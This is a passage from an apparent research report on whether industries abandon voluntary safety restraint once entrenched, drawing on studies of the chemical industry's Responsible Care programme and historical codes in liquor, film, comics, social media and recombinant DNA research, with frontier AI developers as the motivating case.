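Entrenchment can also strengthen or weaken this incentive. If the industry triples in value and the same precaution now saves it 60, each of ten equal firms gains 6 and will pay the 5. If the cost of the precaution also triples, to 15, none will pay. Nor will any pay if the cost stays at 5 but success attracts five more firms of the same size, because each then gains only 4. An industry that becomes entrenched under two or three dominant companies should therefore protect its reputation better than one that becomes entrenched while newcomers keep arriving. Frontier AI has a few very large developers, which favours restraint, but a small one could still cause an accident that discredits them all. Developers also worry that rivals will overtake them if they hold back alone, which gives each a further reason not to.

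Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why a careful firm has difficulty earning a separate reputation. Outsiders cannot interpret one company's detailed safety figures without comparable figures from its rivals, and activists may use the disclosures to attack the company that made them. In AI, the difficulty depends on the kind of harm. Trout points out that users can compare how often chatbots make things up, so a developer gains customers by fixing that, but protection against a rare catastrophe gives it no such advantage. If Trout is right, competition should erode precautions against catastrophe first and may strengthen the ones that customers notice.

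Firms may instead write a joint code, but they rarely do. In *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), Nash counted about seven American trade associations with environmental codes, out of thousands of national associations. Most were in distrusted industries such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug makers, which the public regarded much more highly, had no plans for a code because they saw no need for one. This supports the idea that trusted industries feel less pressure to limit themselves, though Nash compared different industries rather than following one as it gained trust.

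The chemical industry also shows that an entrenched industry can take on new limits. Its trade association, founded in 1872, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People could not have done without chemicals in 1989, but the industry still thought it had to win back the public. *Waves of collectivizing* (Barnett, 2006) describes a similar pattern over the life of an industry, in which firms act alone for long periods and occasionally act together.

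### Why the worst performers join

A joint code creates a new problem if anyone can join. The firms with the worst records have the most to gain from its reputation, because they are the most likely to face lawsuits or protests. If no one checks members' conduct, these firms can get the code's protection without changing how they operate. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox compare such a code to a smoke screen. Without a code, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from its response about how careful it is. They lose that information when every firm cites the same code.

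The code can then break down. As careless firms join, membership becomes a weaker sign of a company's safety, so careful firms benefit less from what they spend on it. They may leave, or stay and do less. Lenox calls the second response moral hazard, because the protection that comes with membership reduces a firm's reason to take care. Trade associations can do little about it, since antitrust law limits how they may punish competitors and, as Nash notes, a member under pressure can quit.

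Adverse selection does not need entrenchment and can start on the day a code opens, as it apparently did in Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong, but that the mix of members did not get worse over the next six years. A code full of careless firms is therefore weak evidence of erosion unless those firms joined late or became careless after joining. Adverse selection is less of a danger where each company writes its own policy, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks, because readers can compare the texts. It becomes a danger again if having any framework is enough to make a developer look responsible.

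### What outsiders can measure at AI developers

Running this calculation for an AI developer requires knowing what its limits cost. Revenue gives only a rough ceiling. Sacra estimated OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion a year in July 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month, but delaying a new model by a month would cost only the extra sales the model would have brought in, plus any customers who left for a rival. Safety spending is also hard to isolate. Trout observes that much of it also makes the product better, so a developer can report a large safety budget while spending little on precautions that only protect outsiders.

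Researchers can partly observe the threat of regulation by following bills, votes, opinion polls and lobbying budgets, or by counting the members of campaign groups, as Maxwell and colleagues did. But a company acts on its own estimate of the threat, which it has little reason to publish. Polls are a poor substitute for that estimate, because a worried public may still have no organization that can get a law passed.

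The possible loss is harder still to estimate. The share-price method that Barnett and King used requires many accidents and many listed companies whose value depends mainly on one industry. Google and Meta are listed, but most of their income comes from advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable record of share prices. Outsiders can use market shares to guess which developer has the most to lose from damage to the industry's reputation. Nobody, including the developers, knows how much a given precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

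Money may also be the wrong measure of what a developer loses by holding back. Trout argues that leading figures in the industry sincerely believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will decide humanity's future. To someone who believes this and trusts their own company more than its rivals, a delay is far worse than any lost sales, and it would have been just as bad before the company had any customers.

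## What do studies of self-regulatory programmes find as they age?

Nobody can yet calculate what restraint is worth to an AI developer. Researchers can at least measure what a safety code achieved in the American chemical industry, because the federal government has required plants to report their releases of each listed toxic chemical since 1987. The industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989, and economists have compared companies that joined with other chemical companies, using data up to 2010.

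A code that achieves little has eroded only if it used to achieve more. For example, a code has eroded if its members pollute 10% less than similar companies in its third year but no less in its fifteenth, whereas it never worked if there was no difference in either year. Most researchers pool all the years into one comparison between members and non-members, which cannot distinguish these two cases, so the evidence on ageing is often in their secondary results.

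### A code without penalties

Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the code to Canada, where the chemical producers' association issued a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. About a dozen companies signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge would use the statement to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. In 1984 the Bhopal gas leak occurred and a poll showed widespread public distrust of the industry. The association made the statement a condition of membership that year.

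The American association followed in October 1989 with ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning, transport and pollution. It told companies which procedures to have but not what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

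### Pollution among the early members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report to the government after smaller spills. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions.

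Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, made mostly chemicals, had well-known names or polluted more heavily. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names and brands they recognized. The link between fame and membership fits the theory of a reputation commons.

Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The findings don't support the idea that the code helped, and they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

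In another test, King and Lenox compared the years before the code with the years after it. From 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster than before, while members kept cutting theirs at roughly the old pace. If members had made an effort at the launch and then lost interest, their cuts should have sped up at least briefly. An average over six years could hide a short burst, but these results give no evidence that the code was effective even at first.

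King and Lenox acknowledge that the pattern could have other explanations, such as members reporting their emissions more honestly and therefore looking dirtier. Their statistical models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. The code also covered much besides routine emissions, and the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so members were improving too.

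### Correcting for who joined

Companies choose whether to join, which can distort the comparison between members and non-members in either direction. If companies that find pollution hard to cut join to look better, the code will seem to slow its members' progress even if it has no effect. If companies that were already about to clean up join, the code will seem to have caused their improvement.

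Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were examining. In their example, local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper or more useful for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can use this kind of variation, known as an instrumental variable, to estimate what membership does to a plant that did not, in effect, choose it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used the share of other plants in the same line of business that belonged to the programme, and whether the company had been in the trade association before 1989, when members had no code to follow.

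The method assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey do not share what they learn with colleagues in Louisiana. If they do, pressure in one place directly reduces pollution in the other, and the estimate is wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in statistical checks, though they acknowledge that no check can prove an instrument valid.

In their working paper, the uncorrected estimate is that members' plants emitted roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. After the correction, the difference was about 5% and could have been due to chance. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of company that joined rather than from the code.

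In the final version, published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The same researchers got estimates of 5% and 15.9% for nearly the same question, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. Membership did not reduce pollution on average in either version.

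The researchers could not establish why joining a pollution code would lead companies to pollute more. Inspectors may have scrutinised members less. Managers may also have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up, which would be a form of decoupling.

The working paper also has the most direct evidence on ageing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger split the years from 1990 to 2001 into four equal periods and estimated the effect of membership in each. Members' plants were dirtier by about 9%, then 5%, then 2%, then 9% again. Only the 9% figures passed even a loose test of statistical significance, and the margins of error overlap. If the code had been weakening, the figures should have risen steadily. They also found that the number of years a plant or its owner had belonged made no difference. On pollution, Responsible Care therefore seems to have been weak from the start and to have stayed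 weak.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a very different result when they studied safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

This is the best evidence that the code achieved something, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline number. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that the data contain only 304 accidents, each involving at least one death or three people in hospital. Members' plants had about 1.6 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants. The estimated benefit therefore depends on a calculation that members' plants would have had 4.3 without the code,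 nearly four times the rate at other plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. When the researchers instead matched members with non-members that resembled them in measurable ways, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Even the smaller estimate points to a benefit, and there are good reasons why a code might prevent accidents without reducing pollution. Accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, while many of the pollutants in the data were legal to release, so companies earned nothing by cutting them. Safety also improves when senior managers pay attention to it, and the code made chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, can require new equipment. The code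 therefore worked where companies had their own reasons to want restraint. It may also have mattered that the industry created the code in response to an accident.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pooled the data from all years, so they cannot show whether the safety benefit grew or faded. If the benefit was real, Responsible Care was strong on safety and weak in another area from early on, and a judgement of the whole programme depends on which area the researcher measures.

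### Tougher rules

Members' pollution changed little in response to the code, but the code became stricter. Nash describes the changes up to 2000, and *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) covers later ones.

| Year | What the American association did |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Made the code a condition of membership, but set no deadline and let only a consultant see each company's progress |
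| 1994 | Offered members an optional outside review of their management systems |
| 1996 | Set a deadline of the end of 1999 and gave a board committee the names of companies that were behind |
| 1998 | Required each company to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly |
| 2000 | Decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the results |
| 2002 | Announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member |
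| 2005–2007 | Started certification and required every member to complete its audits |

At least on paper, the association's obligations grew rather than eroding, even though the economy could not do without the industry. Several pressures contributed. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects, and Ford doubted that the chemical industry's own reviews were good enough. Embarrassment may also have helped. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King recalls that the industry at first resisted the findings he had published with Lenox, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members.

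The law had also caught up with the code. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme because, once they had adopted its practices, it gave them no further way to stand out. As the law expands, a voluntary code can lose most of its voluntary content even if its text stays the same, so anyone who tracks only the text will miss the change. This change is not erosion, because the companies still have to take the precautions.

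The Canadian code tightened in much the same way. The association began publishing members' emissions in 1991, made reporting compulsory in 1993 and introduced outside verification in 1994. By 1999 members had cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% from the 1992 level while producing more. Moffet and colleagues accept that new laws and government programmes explain part of the reduction, but officials and environmental advocates they interviewed agreed that the code had helped get slower companies to improve.

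Canada also offers a rough test of whether firms relax once they have been accepted. By the late 1990s the industry had won over many officials, who had become more willing to accept voluntary commitments in place of regulations, and it used the code to argue against new rules. But in a 1999 survey the public still rated the industry no better than fair at protecting health and the environment. The association kept adding obligations despite its better standing in government, which counts against the idea that official approval is enough to make an industry relax. However, the industry still had a reason to keep trying to win over the public.

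### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox had blamed Responsible Care's weakness on the lack of independent checks and penalties. Once certification became compulsory, other researchers could test the part about independent checks. They compared how members changed after 2005 with how non-members changed over the same years, which removes any trend the two groups shared and leaves whatever certification added.

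Third-party certification seems to have added very little. Vidovic and colleagues' final study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

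One explanation is that auditors check whether a company has procedures for setting goals and measuring its progress, not whether it has reached a particular level of pollution, so a company with an old, dirty plant can still be certified. Timing could also hide a real effect. The association announced certification in 2002, and a company that prepared early would have improved before the period that the researchers treated as certified. Serious accidents are also rare enough that the effect of even a useful reform might not show up in five years of data.

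King was more hopeful, writing that his later research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals. That work appeared in 2005, before the certification requirement had taken full effect, so the later comparisons are better evidence about certification.

The industry's defence of the programme has changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, responded to the critical research by saying that the company believed in the programme's goals but could not give specifics on its compliance. The trade association now publishes figures. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut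 hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition showed a 2% rise since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of plants reporting.

Those figures compare members with their own past, so they cannot show what the code contributed. Companies outside it may have improved as much or more, as they did in the 1990s. Still, the programme has lasted more than 35 years, and members now submit to more inspection than the founders did.

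### Late joiners and expulsions

A programme can weaken even if none of its original members relaxes. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electricity companies promised the federal government they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that joined early were more likely to cooperate in substance, while those that joined late were more likely to do so symbolically, taking part without much effort. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to the pressures on each group.

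Suppose that ten founding companies each cut emissions by 6%, and that ten more later join and cut nothing. The average cut falls from 6% to 3% because the membership has changed, although every founder has kept its promise. An observer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that restraint had eroded. Such a change in membership can happen within a few years, without any entrenchment. Researchers have to follow the same companies over time to distinguish it from erosion. Responsible Care's mix of members stayed stable after 1990, so late joiners do not explain its poor record.

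Some associations protect themselves against symbolic members by expelling them. Nash compares the chemical makers' code with those of chemical distributors, textile manufacturers and forestry companies. The textile code was optional, and only about a third of the association's members took part. The distributors' association went furthest. It launched its code in 1991 and at first asked members only to assess themselves. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to take part in an outside review of their written policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site inspections, it expelled nine more.

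The distributors became stricter because their suppliers wanted it. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, and distributors, tired of a different audit from each supplier, preferred a single strict code. Nash also cites interviews at 16 medium-sized chemical companies. All of them had begun to inspect the firms that carried their goods, though some said that the code had changed little inside their own plants. Chemical makers were thus better at policing other companies than themselves. They could stop using a careless distributor, whereas a trade association that expels a member loses that member's fees and any influence over how it behaves.

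Nash's comparison suggests that a code can gain force with age if it becomes part of how companies do business with one another. Nash measured the rules and penalties and called for studies of the results, so the comparison does not prove that the distributors' code made anyone safer.

### Other programmes, and one that did decline

Vidovic and colleagues also reviewed the wider research on voluntary environmental programmes and found mixed results. Much of the American evidence comes from 33/50, a government scheme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Economists disagree about whether it worked, and it ended in 1995, so researchers could not study how it performed over a longer period. More generally, Vidovic and colleagues criticise the debate for relying on data from the 1990s and on programmes that have since closed or changed their rules.

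The research on ISO 14001, a standard that requires outside audits, is more encouraging. Two of the more careful studies in their review found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. Another, by Russo in 2009, found the opposite of erosion, with emissions falling the longer a plant had operated under the standard. This may partly be a selection effect, since plants that get nothing from certification can let it lapse, leaving the longest records to those that found it useful. But it is also consistent with organizations getting better at following a routine as they repeat it.

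The clearest case of a self-regulatory body that worked and later declined is the New York Clearing House Association, studied by Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013) in *The Failure of Private Regulation*. Manhattan's commercial banks founded it in 1853 to settle payments among themselves, and it also helped contain financial panics by organizing emergency loans. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the largest and best-connected banks began using it for their own benefit. During panics, they denied rivals outside the association equal access to the loans. Some of those rivals failed, the failures spread to member banks, and the crises grew beyond the association's control.

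This decline took about half a century and came after New York's banks had come to depend on the association. Entrenchment therefore probably played a part, because an outsider could not easily do without the emergency loans that the association controlled. Competition played a part too, since the elite banks were using the association against rivals. They valued it enough to take it over, unlike the firm in the usual account, which grows careless once it has won acceptance. The safeguard failed because it no longer protected the rest of the market. The elite banks' own losses show that they had misjudged how far they could neglect everyone else's safety without endangering themselves.

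## Which industries dropped early restraint after they were accepted?

Like the New York Clearing House, which abandoned a safeguard once it was established, five other groups loosened limits they had set early on: American distillers, film studios, comic-book publishers, Facebook and the first genetic engineers. People remember these five cases largely because the limits fell, so they cannot show how often restraint fails, but they do show what happened before each limit fell and whether acceptance had much to do with it.

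### Liquor advertising

Prohibition, the nationwide American ban on alcohol, ended in December 1933. Distillers adopted their first voluntary code within months of repeal, according to the Distilled Spirits Council's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing*. They promised in 1936 to keep their advertisements off the radio, and extended the promise to television in 1948. No document records why, but a spokeswoman for their trade association says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* that the distillers were grateful to have their licences back but still politically insecure, and offered the radio ban as an olive branch.

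The promise lasted 60 years on radio and 48 on television, long after whisky had become an ordinary legal product again. The threat of legislation also remained. Congress held six sets of hearings on alcohol advertising between 1948 and 1954. In 1985 campaigners were still asking it to ban all broadcast advertising of alcohol, including beer and wine, or to make broadcasters give equal time to health messages.

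The liquor industry's ban on television advertising survived a small breach. Domecq, an importer, had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television for years without much controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* traces the challenge from Seagram, a much larger company, to the autumn of 1995, when an advertising agency began offering cable networks a campaign for Absolut vodka. Seagram advertised Crown Royal whiskey on a cable channel in March 1996 and on a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. The Minnesota Daily's *Liquor industry ends era responsible ads* reported that the trade association dropped the ban for everyone on 7 November.

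Seagram complained that the liquor industry's voluntary ban on television advertising penalized spirits because beer and wine faced no such limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). Liquor sales had also been falling for 15 years, which The Christian Science Monitor suggests may have prompted the decision to drop the ban. A bill to ban the advertisements had stalled in Congress by then, so running them carried little legal risk. Distillers had been accepted for decades but kept their promise to stay off television until business was bad, so competition from beer and wine explains the timing better than acceptance does.

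Britain's distillers had voluntarily kept their main brands off commercial television since it began, but they were preparing to end that ban in 1995 (Goldberg, 1995, *Ban on Advertising Spirits to Be Lifted*). European and British rules already restricted what any alcohol advertisement on television could show, so legal limits would remain after the ban ended.

In the United States, the main broadcast networks kept refusing liquor advertisements after distillers had dropped their own limit on broadcasting them. NBC became the first to accept them in December 2001 but backed out the following March, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan run liquor commercials*. Although the distillers had abandoned their most costly limit, they kept adding less costly ones to their code. The Distilled Spirits Council added rules for websites in 1998 and for social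 media in 2011, and in 2003 it began publishing complaints about advertisements and its decisions on them.

### Hollywood's Production Code

The American film studios adopted their Production Code in 1930 as the threat of government regulation grew, according to Backstage's *The Hays Code*. The code required films to be morally upright and to punish wrongdoing. For four years the studios had no way to enforce it, and films that broke it, such as *Baby Face* (1933), still reached cinemas. In 1934 the studios' trade association began requiring films to get its approval before release.

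The office that gave this approval also helped studios get films past official censors. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* describes a 1939 letter in which the office's director, Joseph Breen, warned a studio that British censors would reject any character in its draft script who seemed insane. Breen also advised the studio to film an alternative version of a gallows scene for other censors. Studios that followed such advice were less likely to have to recut finished films.

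Several things weakened the system after the Second World War, including a 1948 Supreme Court ruling that the major studios could no longer control the cinemas in their distribution systems. *Chapitre VII. Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a French history of the Code's decline, argues that Breen's power had rested on controlling access to the market. Once cinemas could choose their own programmes, they could show independent and foreign films that lacked his approval. The change took years. Paramount gave in early because it wanted television licences from a federal agency, but MGM held out until 1955.

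In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned New York's ban on an Italian film, *The Miracle*, and ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech covered films. According to Wikipedia's *Film censorship in the United States*, the ruling reversed a 1915 decision and reduced the threat of government censorship that had justified the Code. The French history says that the major studios took little interest in the case, although it began the process that ended local censorship.

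Television and foreign films gave the studios a commercial reason to change. According to teaching notes from Santa Barbara City College, television sharply reduced cinema attendance, and the studios responded with sex and violence that people could not see at home. *The Decline of the Code* lists both rulings, television, more explicit foreign films and more liberal public attitudes as causes, without ranking them.

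The 1948 ruling probably mattered most because it made the other pressures harder to resist. If the studios had still controlled the cinemas, they could have kept uncensored rivals out of the best ones, whatever audiences wanted. But the Code lasted another 20 years, so losing the cinemas cannot have been enough. The studios also needed a reason to leave the Code. Television and foreign films gave them one, and the 1952 ruling made leaving safer. In 1968 the industry replaced the Code with age ratings, which describe a film's content instead of restricting what studios can make.

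Acceptance is a poor explanation for the end of Hollywood's Production Code because the studios were already making films for a mass audience when they began to enforce it. More liberal attitudes to sex and crime on screen did help to end the Code, but people can become more relaxed about a film's content without becoming more trusting of the company that made it.

### Comic books

Comic-book publishers adopted their code on 26 October 1954, after Senate hearings that year on whether comics encouraged juvenile delinquency. Time's *R.I.P.: The Comics Code Authority* describes the industry as frightened. The code banned vampires, werewolves, cannibalism, the words "horror" and "terror" in titles, and stories that encouraged disrespect for officials, according to ComicsAlliance's *History comics code authority*. A separate office reviewed comics and let publishers print its seal on the covers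 of those it approved.

No further scare on that scale followed. Reason's *The Comics Code Goes Cold* recounts that the panic subsided, the industry softened the rules, and publishers began producing comics for adults. The University of Florida's *The Comics Code* notes that a publisher could remove the seal and still sell the comic, and that anxiety about children had shifted to video games. Comics Beat's *Archie drops the code wertham dead forever* observes that underground and alternative publishers had already shown in the 1970s that comics could find readers without the seal.

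Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and adopted its own ratings. DC followed in January 2011, and Archie, the last publisher using the code, announced its departure a day later. Archie had decided to leave a year earlier but said so only when asked after DC's announcement. By then the code had lasted 56 years, and hardly anyone cared if a comic's cover lacked its seal.

Of the five cases, comics most closely fits the theory that firms relax once outsiders stop asking questions. The regulatory threat faded, scrutiny moved elsewhere, and the limits gradually loosened. But publishers outside the code also did much to make the seal worthless. And comics never became entrenched, since the public could easily have done without them. Publishers could ignore the code because the public had stopped worrying about comics.

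### Facebook and privacy

Facebook opened in 2004 in a market with many competing social networks. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2019) argues that it attracted users partly by promising them privacy, then retreated from that promise as the market consolidated in its favour. A firm with strong rivals cannot easily raise its price, because customers will leave. Facebook charged users no money, so in this account the personal data it collected from them took the place of a price. Once they had few alternatives, the company could collect more data without losing many of them. Srinivasan calls this a form of monopoly rent, the extra profit a company can extract because its customers have nowhere else to go.

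Competition had the opposite effect in the other cases. Seagram dropped a limit because its rivals did not share it, whereas Facebook, on this account, kept its limits while it had rivals and dropped them afterwards. Customer demand may explain the difference. Many early users of social networks cared about who could see their information, so privacy helped sell the product, while keeping whisky off television did not help sell whisky.

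The case is disputed. Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) calls the argument novel, but its author, an early Facebook user, had not read the company's statements as promises. The post also notes that a dominant position in social media is not illegal and finds no sign that Facebook broke antitrust law in reaching it. Limarzi's *Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly* (2020) also rejects the legal case. Facebook argued similarly in Germany, where the antitrust authority had linked the company's data collection to its market power. According to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*, the company said that the regulator was wrong to combine privacy law with antitrust and that it was appealing.

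The legal question matters less here than whether Facebook had limited itself, since a company can retreat from a popular practice without breaking the law or a formal promise. But if the early statements only described the product at the time, Facebook changed its product and did not abandon a limit. The growth of its advertising business could also have led it to collect more data even if it had faced strong rivals.

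If Srinivasan is right, this is the best example of entrenchment among the five, and the retreat took less than 15 years. It fits the version of the theory in which a company relaxes its restraint because its customers can no longer leave.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to grow the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. She dropped the experiment after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, objected that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people.

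In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria drug resistance they did not already have, or that would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed this pause.

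In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts only four or five votes against the final statement. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in 1975 and had to turn the statement into rules.

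Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary Asilomar commitments were "losing their hold on the scientists". This was little more than a year after the meeting, before there was an industry for the public to accept. He issued the NIH guidelines that June partly for this reason. They applied only to research that the NIH funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

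The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. The lowest required ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Some scientists ignored the rules even when their funding was at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during a race to copy the insulin gene. Early in 1977, a young researcher there used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake in February but kept studying the results before destroying the material. An observer who spent three months in another laboratory at the university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed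 almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

#### How the rules loosened

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), an analysis for Congress, records the main changes to the guidelines. Most concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies.

| Date | Change to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | First full revision, with exemptions for some experiments, less containment for others and a formal procedure for further changes |
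| January 1980 | Less containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Less containment and simpler notification for further experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other kinds of host |
| April 1982 | Further revision, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and prior review for certain experiments |

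#### The evidence and its critics

Much of the early case for loosening the rules came from specialists in infectious disease, few of whom the molecular biologists had consulted when writing the guidelines. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the specialists thought it improbable that anyone could turn the K-12 strain into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that the genes of animals and other higher organisms contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, which made a fragment of animal DNA less likely to do anything in a bacterium. In a diary entry on the 1979 rules, Fredrickson attributed the easier treatment of K-12 to a growing realization that such experiments did not pose the hazards scientists had feared.

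Scientists also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing animals to the bacteria. In the critics' account of the American test, presented by Grist, one scientist at a planning meeting said that using known disease-causing bacteria made more scientific sense but would be politically unwise, and another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The critics say that even the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some animals, and that the NIH played this down when it announced in 1979 that the research was safe. European scientists ran a similar experiment in mice, but EMBO, the European organization behind it, acknowledges that many of those involved wanted to do recombinant DNA research themselves.

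These complaints weaken the direct tests more than they weaken the rest of the case, because the evidence that K-12 survives poorly in the gut did not depend on the tumour experiment. Still, the NIH did not propose its wider risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after the first major relaxation had taken effect.

Wright (2016), a historian of science, makes a broader objection in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. Wright argues that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the controversy by pressing their interests, without resolving the technical problems. If so, the rules might have loosened even with weaker evidence.

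#### Money and politics

Commercial interests predated the limits. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar. Genentech, one of the first companies founded to exploit the technique, opened in April 1976. In September 1978 its scientists used an artificial gene to make insulin in bacteria, and the company signed a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year. Yi argues that efforts to promote deregulation and private ownership contributed to the change. But Genentech had already found a way around the rules by making genes artificially, which avoided the unknown fragments of animal DNA that worried the NIH. It therefore needed looser rules less than competitors who worked with natural genes did.

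The threat of legislation also faded just before the rules loosened. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and some would have stopped it altogether until the risks had been assessed. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. On timing alone, the fading threat explains the 1978 revision about as well as the new evidence does.

Some political pressure, however, worked against relaxation. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that an activist health secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new agency may have slowed the revision. Environmentalists also demanded more safeguards. Friends of the Earth sued in 1977 to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another lawsuit was filed to block the NIH's tumour-virus test. The Coalition for Responsible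 Genetics, which prominent scientists supported, warned that the guidelines did not cover private laboratories.

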